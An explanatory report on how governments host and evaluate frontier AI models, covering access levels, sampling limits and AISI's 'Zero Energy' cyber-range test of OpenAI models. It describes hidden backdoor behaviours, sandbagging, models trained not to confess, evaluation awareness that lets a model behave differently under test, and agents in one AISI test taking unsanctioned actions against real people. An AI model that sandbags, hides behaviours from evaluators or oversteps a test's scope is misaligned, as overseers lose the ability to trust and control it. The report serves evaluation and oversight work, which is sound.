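# Where governments test frontier AI models: developer-hosted and government-held arrangements compared

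## What governments test, and what it means to host the test

Governments test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, for abilities that could threaten national security or public safety. Much of this testing happens before release, while the model is still a trade secret. Before a test starts, the government and the developer have to agree on whose computers will run the model, who will hold a copy of it, and what the evaluators may do to it. Arrangements range from a login on the developer's servers to a copy of the whole model in a government building.

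### The model and its versions

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the British defence think tank RUSI, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model, typically a large language model, at the cutting edge of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it more specifically as a model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Under either definition, a model stops being a frontier model as better ones arrive.

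Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines, retrain it and remove its refusals without the developer knowing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore keep the weights of their leading models private and sell only access to the models. Other developers publish their weights. Hosting is mostly not an issue for these "open-weight" models, because any government can download them and test them on its own computers. The White House told developers in August 2026 that its new testing programme would exclude open-weight models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). That is a sizeable omission if the UK's AI Security Institute is right that recent open models perform as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

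Developers save a model's weights repeatedly during training. Each saved version is called a checkpoint, and tests before release typically run on one. The released product may have been trained further after that checkpoint, so testers can only infer that the checkpoint's results apply to it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an assessment can become misleading within days or weeks of its date.

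A commercially available model refuses many dangerous requests, and filters around it catch others. An evaluator who meets a refusal learns something about the safeguards but little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. Some tests therefore use a reduced-safeguard version, a copy the developer supplies with refusals or filters weakened or removed. US evaluators frequently receive such copies, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency. Evaluators still need the ordinary version to test whether the safeguards hold under attack.

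### Three worries

AI models' ability to help with cyberattacks has driven most of the official activity in 2026. In June an anonymous US official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours during a joint exercise with intelligence agencies (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner had earlier made a stronger claim, telling a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official's account is more careful, because finding a flaw is a step short of exploiting it, and the official said the quick discoveries did not mean that Mythos could exploit the flaws in the same time. Still, a government that learns of such an ability only after a model's release has lost its chance to patch first. The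 problem also extends beyond one company's model. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the administration that the Mythos models were good at this work but "not uniquely good".

The second worry is that a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Evaluators test whether the model gives a malicious person real help with a harmful task, which the field calls uplift. One way to measure uplift is to have some people attempt a related but harmless task with the model and others without it, then compare how far they get. A written test alone may overstate the danger, because a model can score well on biology questions and still give little help to someone who lacks laboratory skill.

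The third is loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own conduct. US agencies gave it a working definition in October 2026, in guidance on incidents during training and evaluation. According to *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* in the National Law Review, a control incident is one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The agencies treat an action as instructed even if the agent is obeying a malicious command planted by an attacker. Evaluators testing for loss of control look for behavior such as deception, sabotage and the covert pursuit of goals that nobody assigned.

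These worries affect the choice of arrangement in different ways. A test for cyber or weapons uplift may use secret material, and a government that runs it on a company's servers risks revealing the questions to the company. A test for deception benefits from access to the model's internals, which exposes more of what the company wants to protect.

### The public testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Since October, official guidance and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) have called the Commerce Department's testers the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This is probably because of an executive order to rename AI "super intelligence", which Dinner (2026) describes in *We are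 getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and says it has priority access to top models. It assessed 30 models in its first two years.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act of 2024. Acting for the Commission, it can demand access to a model in order to evaluate it, and providers that refuse can be fined.

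Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2026), gave a formal role to the US National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence and cyber agency. The NSA's director decides which models cross a classified threshold of cyber capability and count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then offer these models to the government for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

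CAISI and AISI are testing institutes and can test only what a developer agrees to supply, in the form and for the time it chooses. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers who give outside assessors access to non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The AI Office is a regulator and can insist on access, but a legal right to access does not by itself settle where the model should run. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promises external evaluators "sufficient access", and researchers still disagree about what would be sufficient.

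The NSA fits neither description well. Breaking Defense (2026) wrote that there was "no opting-out" of its oversight, which is true of the designation, since the director can label a model without the developer's agreement. But the order creates no licensing or approval power, and to run its benchmark on an unreleased model, the agency would in practice need the developer to provide the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists refusal by major developers among the scheme's possible gaps. Still, consent is not entirely free, because a company considering whether to decline a voluntary test knows that the government has other means of pressure. Ten days after the order, the same administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off its two newest models, and Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer.

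### Four arrangements

In query access, the model stays on the developer's servers. Evaluators send it inputs through an API and read its outputs, much as a paying customer would, but they often get higher usage limits and a version with reduced safeguards.

Evaluators can also work at the developer's offices, on the developer's equipment. Some visit only to read documents that the company will not let out of the building. The most extensive arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company for a long period with nearly the same access as an employee.

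A third group of arrangements relies on technical safeguards. A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. Attestation is a signed report from the hardware that lets each side check which code is running inside the enclave. A remote research environment is a controlled workspace where approved evaluators can run analyses on a model but cannot remove it. CAISI showed interest in this approach in March 2026, when it partnered with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

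Finally, the developer can transfer the weights to a government facility, where officials run the model on government computers. The facility may be a classified environment, meaning that a government has accredited its premises and computers for secret information.

### Hosting, custody and permitted use

People often use the word "access" to cover three separate questions: whose machines run the model (hosting), who controls a stored copy of the weights (custody), and what the evaluator may do with the model (permitted use). Permitted use can range from typing questions to retraining the model or recording its internal states as it runs.

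| Arrangement | Whose machines run the model | Who has custody of the weights | What the evaluator can typically do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | The developer's, or its cloud supplier's | The developer | Send inputs and read outputs |
| Work at the developer's offices | The developer's | The developer | Whatever the company's tools and rules allow, sometimes including internals |
| Secure enclave or remote research environment | Either side's, or a third party's | The developer, as long as it controls the keys; the host may store a locked copy | Run approved analyses, sometimes on internals |
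| Transfer to a government facility | The government's | The government, as well as the developer | Anything technically, and on paper what the agreement permits |

An evaluator can have extensive use of a model without custody of its weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of controls for AI companies' own data centres, describes "weight enclaves", which are isolated networks, each inside a single building. Staff may train a model or study its internals there, while barriers at the network's edge let queries through and keep the weights in. (These are different from the hardware enclaves above.) An evaluator whom the company admitted to such a network could do nearly everything that possession of the weights allows, without taking a copy away. Conversely, a government could hold a full copy under an agreement that restricts it to a fixed list of tests.

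Public statements seldom separate the three. NIST wrote in its May announcement that developers "provide CAISI with models" and that the agreements "support testing in classified environments". It did not say whose machines those environments use or who holds the weights, and its wording could equally describe transferring the models or giving access through an API key. Reuters, describing the same practice in *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*, wrote that developers "hand over" versions of their models, which sounds to an ordinary reader like a transfer of custody.

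The same ambiguity appears in Defense One's reporting on the NSA, whose deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". That might mean access to a service the company controls, to a version inside a government environment, or for testing the security of classified networks. It might also have little to do with evaluation, since the NSA wants these models for its own work, and daily use does not amount to testing.

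### A hard case: the government-accredited cloud

Suppose a developer installs a model in a commercial cloud that the government has accredited for official data. The developer's engineers start the model, maintain it and hold the administrator credentials, while government evaluators log in from their offices. The parts of this arrangement already exist. In August 2026 OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models to federal customers through an enterprise service authorised under FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies. That service was for everyday use, but a test could be run the same way.

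The developer is the host here because it operates the model, even though it rents the hardware. Accreditation doesn't make this government hosting, because it certifies only that the machines meet a security standard. The developer also keeps custody as long as only its staff can copy or unlock the weights, though a third company, the cloud provider, has the physical disks. The contract determines the permitted use, which could be limited to queries or go much deeper. Unless the contract grants more than queries, this arrangement is query access with stronger security.

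A test in the accredited cloud would stop if the developer withdrew. Parts of the NSA were in roughly that position in 2026, when they temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute between the company and the administration. That dispute began with another arm of the same government, which suggests that relying on a company-run service also exposes an agency to conflicts it did not start.

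If the same engineers work on a classified government network instead, custody passes to the government in substance, or is at least shared, even if nobody on the government side has touched the model. The government owns the machines and controls every exit from the building, so the developer's staff could not quietly take the copy away, and officials could keep it if the company left. Custody depends less on who employs the staff than on who can copy the weights, delete them or switch off the machine.

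### Depth, security and independence

This report compares the arrangements on depth, security and independence. Depth is how much an evaluator can find out about what the model can do and tends to do. Security is how well the arrangement protects the model's weights, the government's test material and computer systems outside the test from theft, leakage or damage. Independence is whether the evaluator can choose the tests, reach conclusions and report them without the developer or a political superior influencing the result.

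## How much a test can find at each level of access

How much a test can find depends mostly on what the evaluator may see and change. With black-box access, evaluators choose the inputs and see only the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives evaluators everything, including the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted this scheme from software testing, and several later frameworks build on its version.

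A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The intermediate numbers in this computation are called activations. Gradients measure how much a small change to the input or the weights would change the output, so an attacker can use them to search for an input that makes the model fail. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples, which changes the weights.

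### Three proposed levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turned the scheme into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one below and combines access to the model with information about it and time to study it.

| What the evaluator can do | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
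|---|---|---|---|
| Sample outputs, including from checkpoints and reduced-safeguard versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the model's raw reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switch input and output filters on or off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| See token probabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune on the evaluator's own data | No | Yes | Yes, with any training objective |
| Read or alter activations | No | No | Yes |
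| Compute gradients | No | No | Yes |
| Consult the developer's information | System prompt, topics in the training data, outline of safeguards | Also settings and detailed test methods | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data |
| Time available | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

AL1 provides more access than it may appear to, especially in testing time. By comparison, AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for covert scheming, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the other end of the access scale, Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box methods on closed models. They relied on public information, so a confidential government arrangement may have gone further.

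Papers define these labels differently. Hurel and colleagues adopted the same three levels but moved raw reasoning and system prompts up to AL2. Casper and colleagues excluded fine-tuning from ordinary grey-box access, whereas AL2 includes it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, count several methods of studying activations as grey-box, which the other two schemes mostly reserve for deeper access. Readers therefore learn much less from an announcement that a government had "grey-box access" than from a list of the operations it was permitted.

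### A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs

If a model sabotages a certain kind of task once in every 10,000 runs, a service that handles a million such tasks a day would produce about 100 sabotaged ones. Evaluators would therefore want to detect the behavior before release.

Call the rate p, here 0.0001. The chance that one run looks clean is 1 − p, and if the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all look clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once needs to bring that figure down to 0.05:

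n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The exact answer is 29,956 runs, and the 3/p shortcut gives 30,000. The shortcut also works in reverse. After n clean runs, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/n.

If the developer's interface allows 1,000 runs a day (an illustrative figure), 30,000 runs take 30 days. An evaluator with a five-day window gets 5,000 runs and a 39% chance of seeing the sabotage at least once. Twenty days of testing raise that to 86%. Tests of AI agents are slower because a single run may involve hours of work with tools. At 100 runs a day, the chance of seeing the sabotage in five days is about 5%. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits can prevent statistically significant results. Here, the limits allow so few runs that a test in which no sabotage appears provides very little evidence about rare behaviour.

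Even 30,000 is optimistic, because p depends on the prompts. If the sabotage occurs only when the input contains a phrase nobody on the team thinks to try, p is zero for every prompt they use, and no number of runs will reveal it.

Token probabilities shorten the search in some cases. If the behaviour depends on a single token, such as "approve" instead of "reject", and the model answers without reasoning first, the evaluator can read the 0.0001 probability directly from one run. Most sabotage could be worded in countless ways, and the evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. Still, probabilities carry more information than a tally of outputs, so the evaluator needs fewer samples for the same precision.

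Fine-tuning raises the rate at which a model shows the behaviour being tested for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a small fraction of the trainable weights. A model that already has the tendency should learn the behaviour despite this limit, while one that lacks it should struggle. Updating all of the weights would not distinguish the two, because any model then learns the behaviour.

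Researchers built five pairs of models with 8 billion parameters each. One model in each pair had a hidden flaw, such as failing to warn users of obvious dangers, that appeared only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. The other was a control without the flaw. Ten prompting attacks, with 100 completions per model for each attack, did not distinguish the flawed models from the controls. Fine-tuning 5% of the parameters on 450 examples distinguished them in all five pairs, and the evaluators did not need to know the trigger.

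The method also worked on a tendency that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, and an earlier large-scale search had found prompts that bring this out. The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable weights free to change, the model reached 64% of its fully fine-tuned score for fake code execution and 0% for the other two behaviours.

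These results do not prove that fine-tuning would beat 30,000 queries on a frontier model. The largest model in the study had 35 billion parameters, and Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. The evaluator must also guess which behaviour to look for, though an approximate guess may be enough, since the method worked on seven further models with examples only related to the hidden behaviour.

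Reading activations can help testers find information that a model has but does not reveal in its answers. In one case from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a user asked a model to state the user's gender. The model refused, but its activations during the refusal carried strong signals for "female". Asking again would probably have produced more refusals.

### The argument against black-box audits

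Casper and his co-authors made the general case for deeper access in 2024. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. A finite set of queries can show that a failure exists but, without further assumptions, cannot show that it is absent.
2. Evaluators pick their queries by judgement, so the results inherit their blind spots. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them and leave the underlying fault in place.
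3. Outputs hide which part of the system produced them. A refusal might come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and fixing a fault requires knowing which.
4. Access to internals adds techniques that queries cannot supply, including attacks guided by gradients, direct changes to activations and fine-tuning that revives suppressed abilities.
5. Developers can grant such access at tolerable risk through restricted interfaces, supervised premises and legal duties of confidentiality.

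They conclude from this, more modestly than the paper's title suggests, that audit reports should state what access the auditors had and that anyone who wants closer scrutiny should arrange deeper access.

The claims about queries are hard to dispute, and the sampling calculation is a special case of them. A later section covers the security claim. The main question is whether evaluators who have the extra techniques find more. The 2024 paper acknowledges that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, partly because gradients are harder to use on text than on images, and that methods for interpreting activations are imperfect. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) adds that the 2024 paper offered no concrete procedure for a white-box audit, and supplies one for bias, in which the auditor shifts the model's internal representation of a concept and checks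 whether its decisions change. This procedure often revealed substantial bias where tests on inputs and outputs showed little.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the most systematic evidence on the other side in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses at what was wrong. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was correct in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, was a black-box tool in which a helper model wrote many varied openings and the target model continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that read or altered activations did worse than the best black-box tools. On the easiest group of models, these tools raised success from 40.2%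 to 46.9% on average, and one of them, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%.

This is strong evidence against the assumption that seeing inside a model automatically reveals more, but it doesn't settle the question. The benchmark didn't include fine-tuning or gradient-guided attacks, two of the main techniques in the 2024 argument. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, often failed to use good evidence when a tool produced it. A skilled human team might do better. The most successful tool also needs an interface that accepts raw text outside the chat format, so evaluators would have to request one. The black-box advantage also shrank on the models whose training against confession was hardest to overcome.

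*Activation Oracles* (2025) reports more favourable results for white-box methods. Its oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three tasks. AuditBench also tested oracles, which improved on plain chat for 8 of the 14 behaviours but did not match the best black-box tools. The results may differ because AuditBench's investigator had to work out for itself what to look for and how to interpret the answers.

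Fine-tuning has the better record in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a contest about models that deliberately underperform. One team built models that hid their ability by imitating weaker ones. Another team, working under a time limit, classified one model in five correctly, and two in five once it could train the models. Those scores are poor, but training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. This method requires a known correct answer, which open-ended tasks may not have. Activation-based detectors looked promising, but the testers could not interpret or calibrate them well enough to rely on them.

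On the evidence so far, fine-tuning is the most valuable addition to plain queries, particularly for finding abilities that a model conceals. The evidence for an improvement is therefore stronger for the step from AL1 to AL2 than for the step from AL2 to AL3.

### When the model recognises the test

All of these methods are less reliable if the model behaves differently when tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors at AISI, tested how well 12 models could tell 413 evaluation transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score is the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of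 the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

The study measured whether models can recognize a test when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they act on the answer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, treats these as separate and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which one was measured. A model may also be reacting only to a test's format, such as multiple-choice questions, without understanding its wider situation.

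Access to a model's raw reasoning gives evaluators some view of whether it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic reported that written signs of this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over training. Li and colleagues point out that such signs give only a minimum for how often models recognise tests, because a model can do so without writing it down. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned the evaluation too often for the results to be reliable.

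Evaluation awareness also undermines the sampling calculation, which assumes that the rate in the test equals the rate in use. If a model never sabotages work when it suspects it is being tested, 30,000 clean runs give a precise estimate of its sabotage rate under those conditions, but not in use. More queries won't fix this, although more realistic tests might.

The case for white-box access is stronger here. The same 2026 study trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models and found that all six represented test prompts and real ones differently. Earlier researchers had altered the activations linked to test awareness, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. An evaluator with AL3 access could run a test with and without suppressing that awareness and compare the results, which a black-box evaluator cannot do. The comparison would need care because the intervention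 might also affect other things.

### Why a deeper test need not happen in a government building

Evaluators can use all of these techniques without having custody of the weights. With what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, an evaluator can run any analysis through an interface on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. Some of this access already exists commercially. OpenAI, for example, has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an API, and Kane and colleagues think such services could support their method with some modification. Under another proposal, evaluators experiment freely on a mock model and use it to write their analysis code, which the developer then runs on the real model.

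Building an interface that is flexible, thorough and secure at once was still a research problem in 2024. Enclaves, covered in a later section, are one attempt to solve it. Deeper access also carries a security risk even when no file leaves the building, because some readings of the model's internals could help an evaluator reconstruct parts of it.

A government with its own copy of a model may lack the means to study it. It needs software that suits the model's design and enough computing power to run the model. To fine-tune the model well, it needs settings that developers may spend weeks or months working out. Some interpretability tools have to be trained separately for each model. The government also needs people who can tell a real signal from noise, which was the difficult part of both AuditBench and the sandbagging contest. Officials who hold the weights but have only a chat window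 to work with can run only black-box tests.

### What documents and staff can add

Some of the information evaluators need isn't in the weights. Casper and his co-authors call access to training data, source code, design documents and internal test results "outside-the-box" access. Evaluators can use this material to decide where to look. Suppose an internal report shows that sabotage is concentrated in one type of task, where it occurs in 1 in 100 runs. An evaluator who has read the report needs 299 runs of that type of task for a 95% chance of seeing sabotage, compared with about 30,000 runs for an evaluator without it.

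Internal results also let outsiders check a developer's claims. When METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tested an OpenAI model, the company assured it that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. This assurance was useful, but METR could not verify it as it could have verified the full reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have given government testers at AISI and CAISI more information about safeguards, including how their filters work and which weaknesses the companies already knew about.

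Brundage and colleagues extend the list to governance records, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff. They argue that some risks come from how a company uses and protects its models, and that a model can cause harm inside the company without reaching a customer. Testing the weights would not show who can override a safety decision or whether employees already run an unreleased model with fewer restrictions. Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, which is one reason to place evaluators inside the company.

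Documents and interviews can't replace testing. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who can only query the model would find a hidden backdoor very hard to detect, even with the full training data and specification. The developer also supplies the documents and employs the people who answer the questions. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits on a four-level scale according to how much the auditor must take on trust. At the top level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that neither of the two highest levels was feasible yet.

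## Query access to a model on the developer's servers

With query access, the government gets an account on the developer's service, and the model stays on the developer's servers. Most of the equipment already exists because developers run the same kind of service for paying customers. Government tests use the service differently, usually by running the model as an agent. The model writes commands, software on the government's side carries them out and returns the results, and this cycle sometimes continues for days.

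In December 2026, AISI published a cyber test of three OpenAI models that shows how large such a test can be.

### The Zero Energy evaluation

A cyber range is a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish. AISI used to build its ranges around a chain of planted weaknesses. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these, The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a newer range with stronger defences and no planted route, which simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research.

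Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range's design, drawing on AISI's technical report. The US security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, helped review its security architecture. The range's corporate, management and research networks each have a separate forest in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for controlling who can log in to what. The defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors each computer for attacks.

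Each model started on a machine loaded with attack tools that could reach the network, but it had no login details. AISI asked it to recover the password hash of the research network's main administrator account and gave it no hints. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an attacker can often log in with this kind of hash without unscrambling it.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost per solve |
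|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, a figure featured prominently in press reports. Its median run took almost three times as long and used 73.1 million tokens. If the runs were independent, twelve successes out of twelve imply a success rate above about 78% on this range, with 95% confidence.

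Both Astra models treated the defences as a research problem, forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the top level of the company's scale for cyber capability. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI thinks its results support that rating, so the test gave the public an outside check on OpenAI's claim about its own product.

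The main flaw in the test was a misconfigured router that let models forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network. The models effectively started with a foothold there, and could reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI's own review had missed the error, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The next version of the range will have separate tests for starting outside and inside the network.

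Other conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-defended company. No security team was watching, the software lacked the latest patches, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because the feature did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. The results don't show that a model could get past a capable security team.

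AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better supporting software, a larger budget or human help might have improved the models' performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence than the Astra models' successes, because AISI accepts that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

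### How AISI probably reached the models

OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security and Thesis9 both describe the test in some detail, but neither reports whose computers it ran on.

The circumstances suggest that the tests ran on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in September and was already running it there for customers. AISI also priced the runs at OpenAI's public API rates, though it could have done that wherever the model ran. AISI's *Incident Report* on an earlier cyber test, in July, refers to switching off "model-provider cyber classifiers". Developers normally run these filters around their own services, so a government that had only the weights would have none to switch off.

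Query access is the most likely explanation, but the evidence does not rule out a copy of the model on AISI's machines.

### One test from start to finish

The two sides first agree on which model and risks to test, the dates, and which safeguards to remove. Press accounts of Zero Energy don't give these details, so this step is inferred. For a cyber test, the scope should also specify which systems the agent may access. In the July test, AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people over the internet, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

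Judging again by how commercial services work, the developer then issues credentials, usually a secret key that identifies the account and connects it to the unreleased model. After the July alert, AISI "disabled internal access to the most capable models" while it investigated, so it also controls access on its own side.

The evidence about the model OpenAI supplied is better. According to Diario TI, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and AISI's own post confirms that the cyber safeguards were off. It is less clear what "off" meant. A developer can disable a filter for one account without changing the model, but refusals learned in training are part of the weights, so removing them usually requires a different version of the model. Thesis9 takes AISI to mean both kinds of safeguard. AISI's report on the July test mentions only filters.

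Next, evaluators connect the model to the test. In July, AISI ran the agents' tools in its own research environment, inside virtual machines that separated them from the rest of its systems. The Zero Energy runs took place with the internet off, as Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying. If OpenAI hosted the model, one connection must still have been open. The likely set-up is a control program outside the simulated network that repeats four steps:

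1. It sends the model the objective and everything that has happened so far.
2. The model replies with a command.
3. The program runs the command on the attack machine, which has no internet connection.
4. It adds the output to the record and sends the record back to the model.

The simulated network can therefore be offline while the text of the attack travels to the developer and back. AISI separately monitored the models' actions to keep them within the test, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

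AISI must have run some of the attacks in parallel, because the twelve GPT-6.2 Astra runs took at least 124 hours in total and testing lasted four days, or 96 hours. Half of the runs took at least 15.4 hours each, and none took less than 5.3 hours.

Scoring was simple, since the model either produced the correct hash or did not. Finding out how the model reached its result takes much longer because somebody has to interpret tens of millions of tokens. For the July runs, AISI combined automated scanning of the transcripts with manual analysis by experts.

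Ending access is the least documented step. Presumably the developer cancels the keys and either deletes its logs or keeps them for an agreed period, while the government archives its own transcripts.

### What the developer can see

The connection to the developer's servers can be encrypted, but an ordinary service must decrypt the text before the model can process it. The developer can therefore read everything the evaluators send and everything the model writes. If the interface hides the model's raw reasoning from the government's evaluators, the developer can still read it.

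Agent tests reveal a lot to the developer because the result of every command goes back to the model on its servers. If OpenAI hosted the Zero Energy runs and kept ordinary logs, those logs would contain the objective, each tool's output, the parts of the network the models explored, the weaknesses they found and the winning hash. An engineer could reconstruct much of the range from twelve such transcripts. The transcripts would not include the parts of the network no model visited, AISI's later analysis or the results of other companies' models.

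This exposure could make the test less useful. AISI plans to run Zero Energy on models from other companies. If OpenAI trained its next model on these logs, the model would have an unfair advantage, and its score would overstate its ability to attack an unfamiliar network. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this. A company could also do it by accident if it collected training data from its logs without excluding government accounts.

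The contents of some tests are sensitive. A question about one step in making a weapon can reveal which step officials consider the hardest, and a simulation of a real government network can reveal how that network is built. Simulating a fictional company's network instead avoids exposing the real one. The model's answers may also be sensitive. If an agent discovers a previously unknown flaw in widely used software during a test, the developer's logs will show how to exploit it.

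Governments have three main remedies, and each leaves something uncovered.

Under no-retention terms, the developer promises to delete prompts and outputs once it has sent the reply, and not to train on them. Deletion leaves less for a thief or a curious employee to find later. The developer can still read the text while the model runs, and the government cannot inspect the servers to confirm the deletion.

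The developer also has a good reason to resist such terms, because it should want to closely watch any account with safeguards removed. OpenAI offers approved security professionals a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests, but it still monitors their use. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI mentions monitoring entire trajectories, including the model's reasoning, though this may apply only to use inside the company. A sensible compromise would be to keep logs briefly and let a few named employees open them only after an alert, though the government would still have to trust the developer to follow this rule.

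A separate account keeps government prompts apart from customer traffic, which makes it easier to restrict who can read them and to exclude them from training. Anyone with access to the account can also see that the traffic is a government test. The developer could serve that account a different model from the one it releases, which is an issue of evaluator independence. Officials could instead buy an ordinary account under a neutral name, but the public safeguards would then apply to their tests.

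The safest remedy is to withhold the sensitive material. Evaluators can replace a secret task with a harmless one that needs similar skills, and keep the scoring on their own machines. They can also retire questions after one use. However, results on a substitute may be a poor predictor of results on the real task, and retiring a test prevents comparisons between models. Retiring Zero Energy after one use would also waste the five months it took to build.

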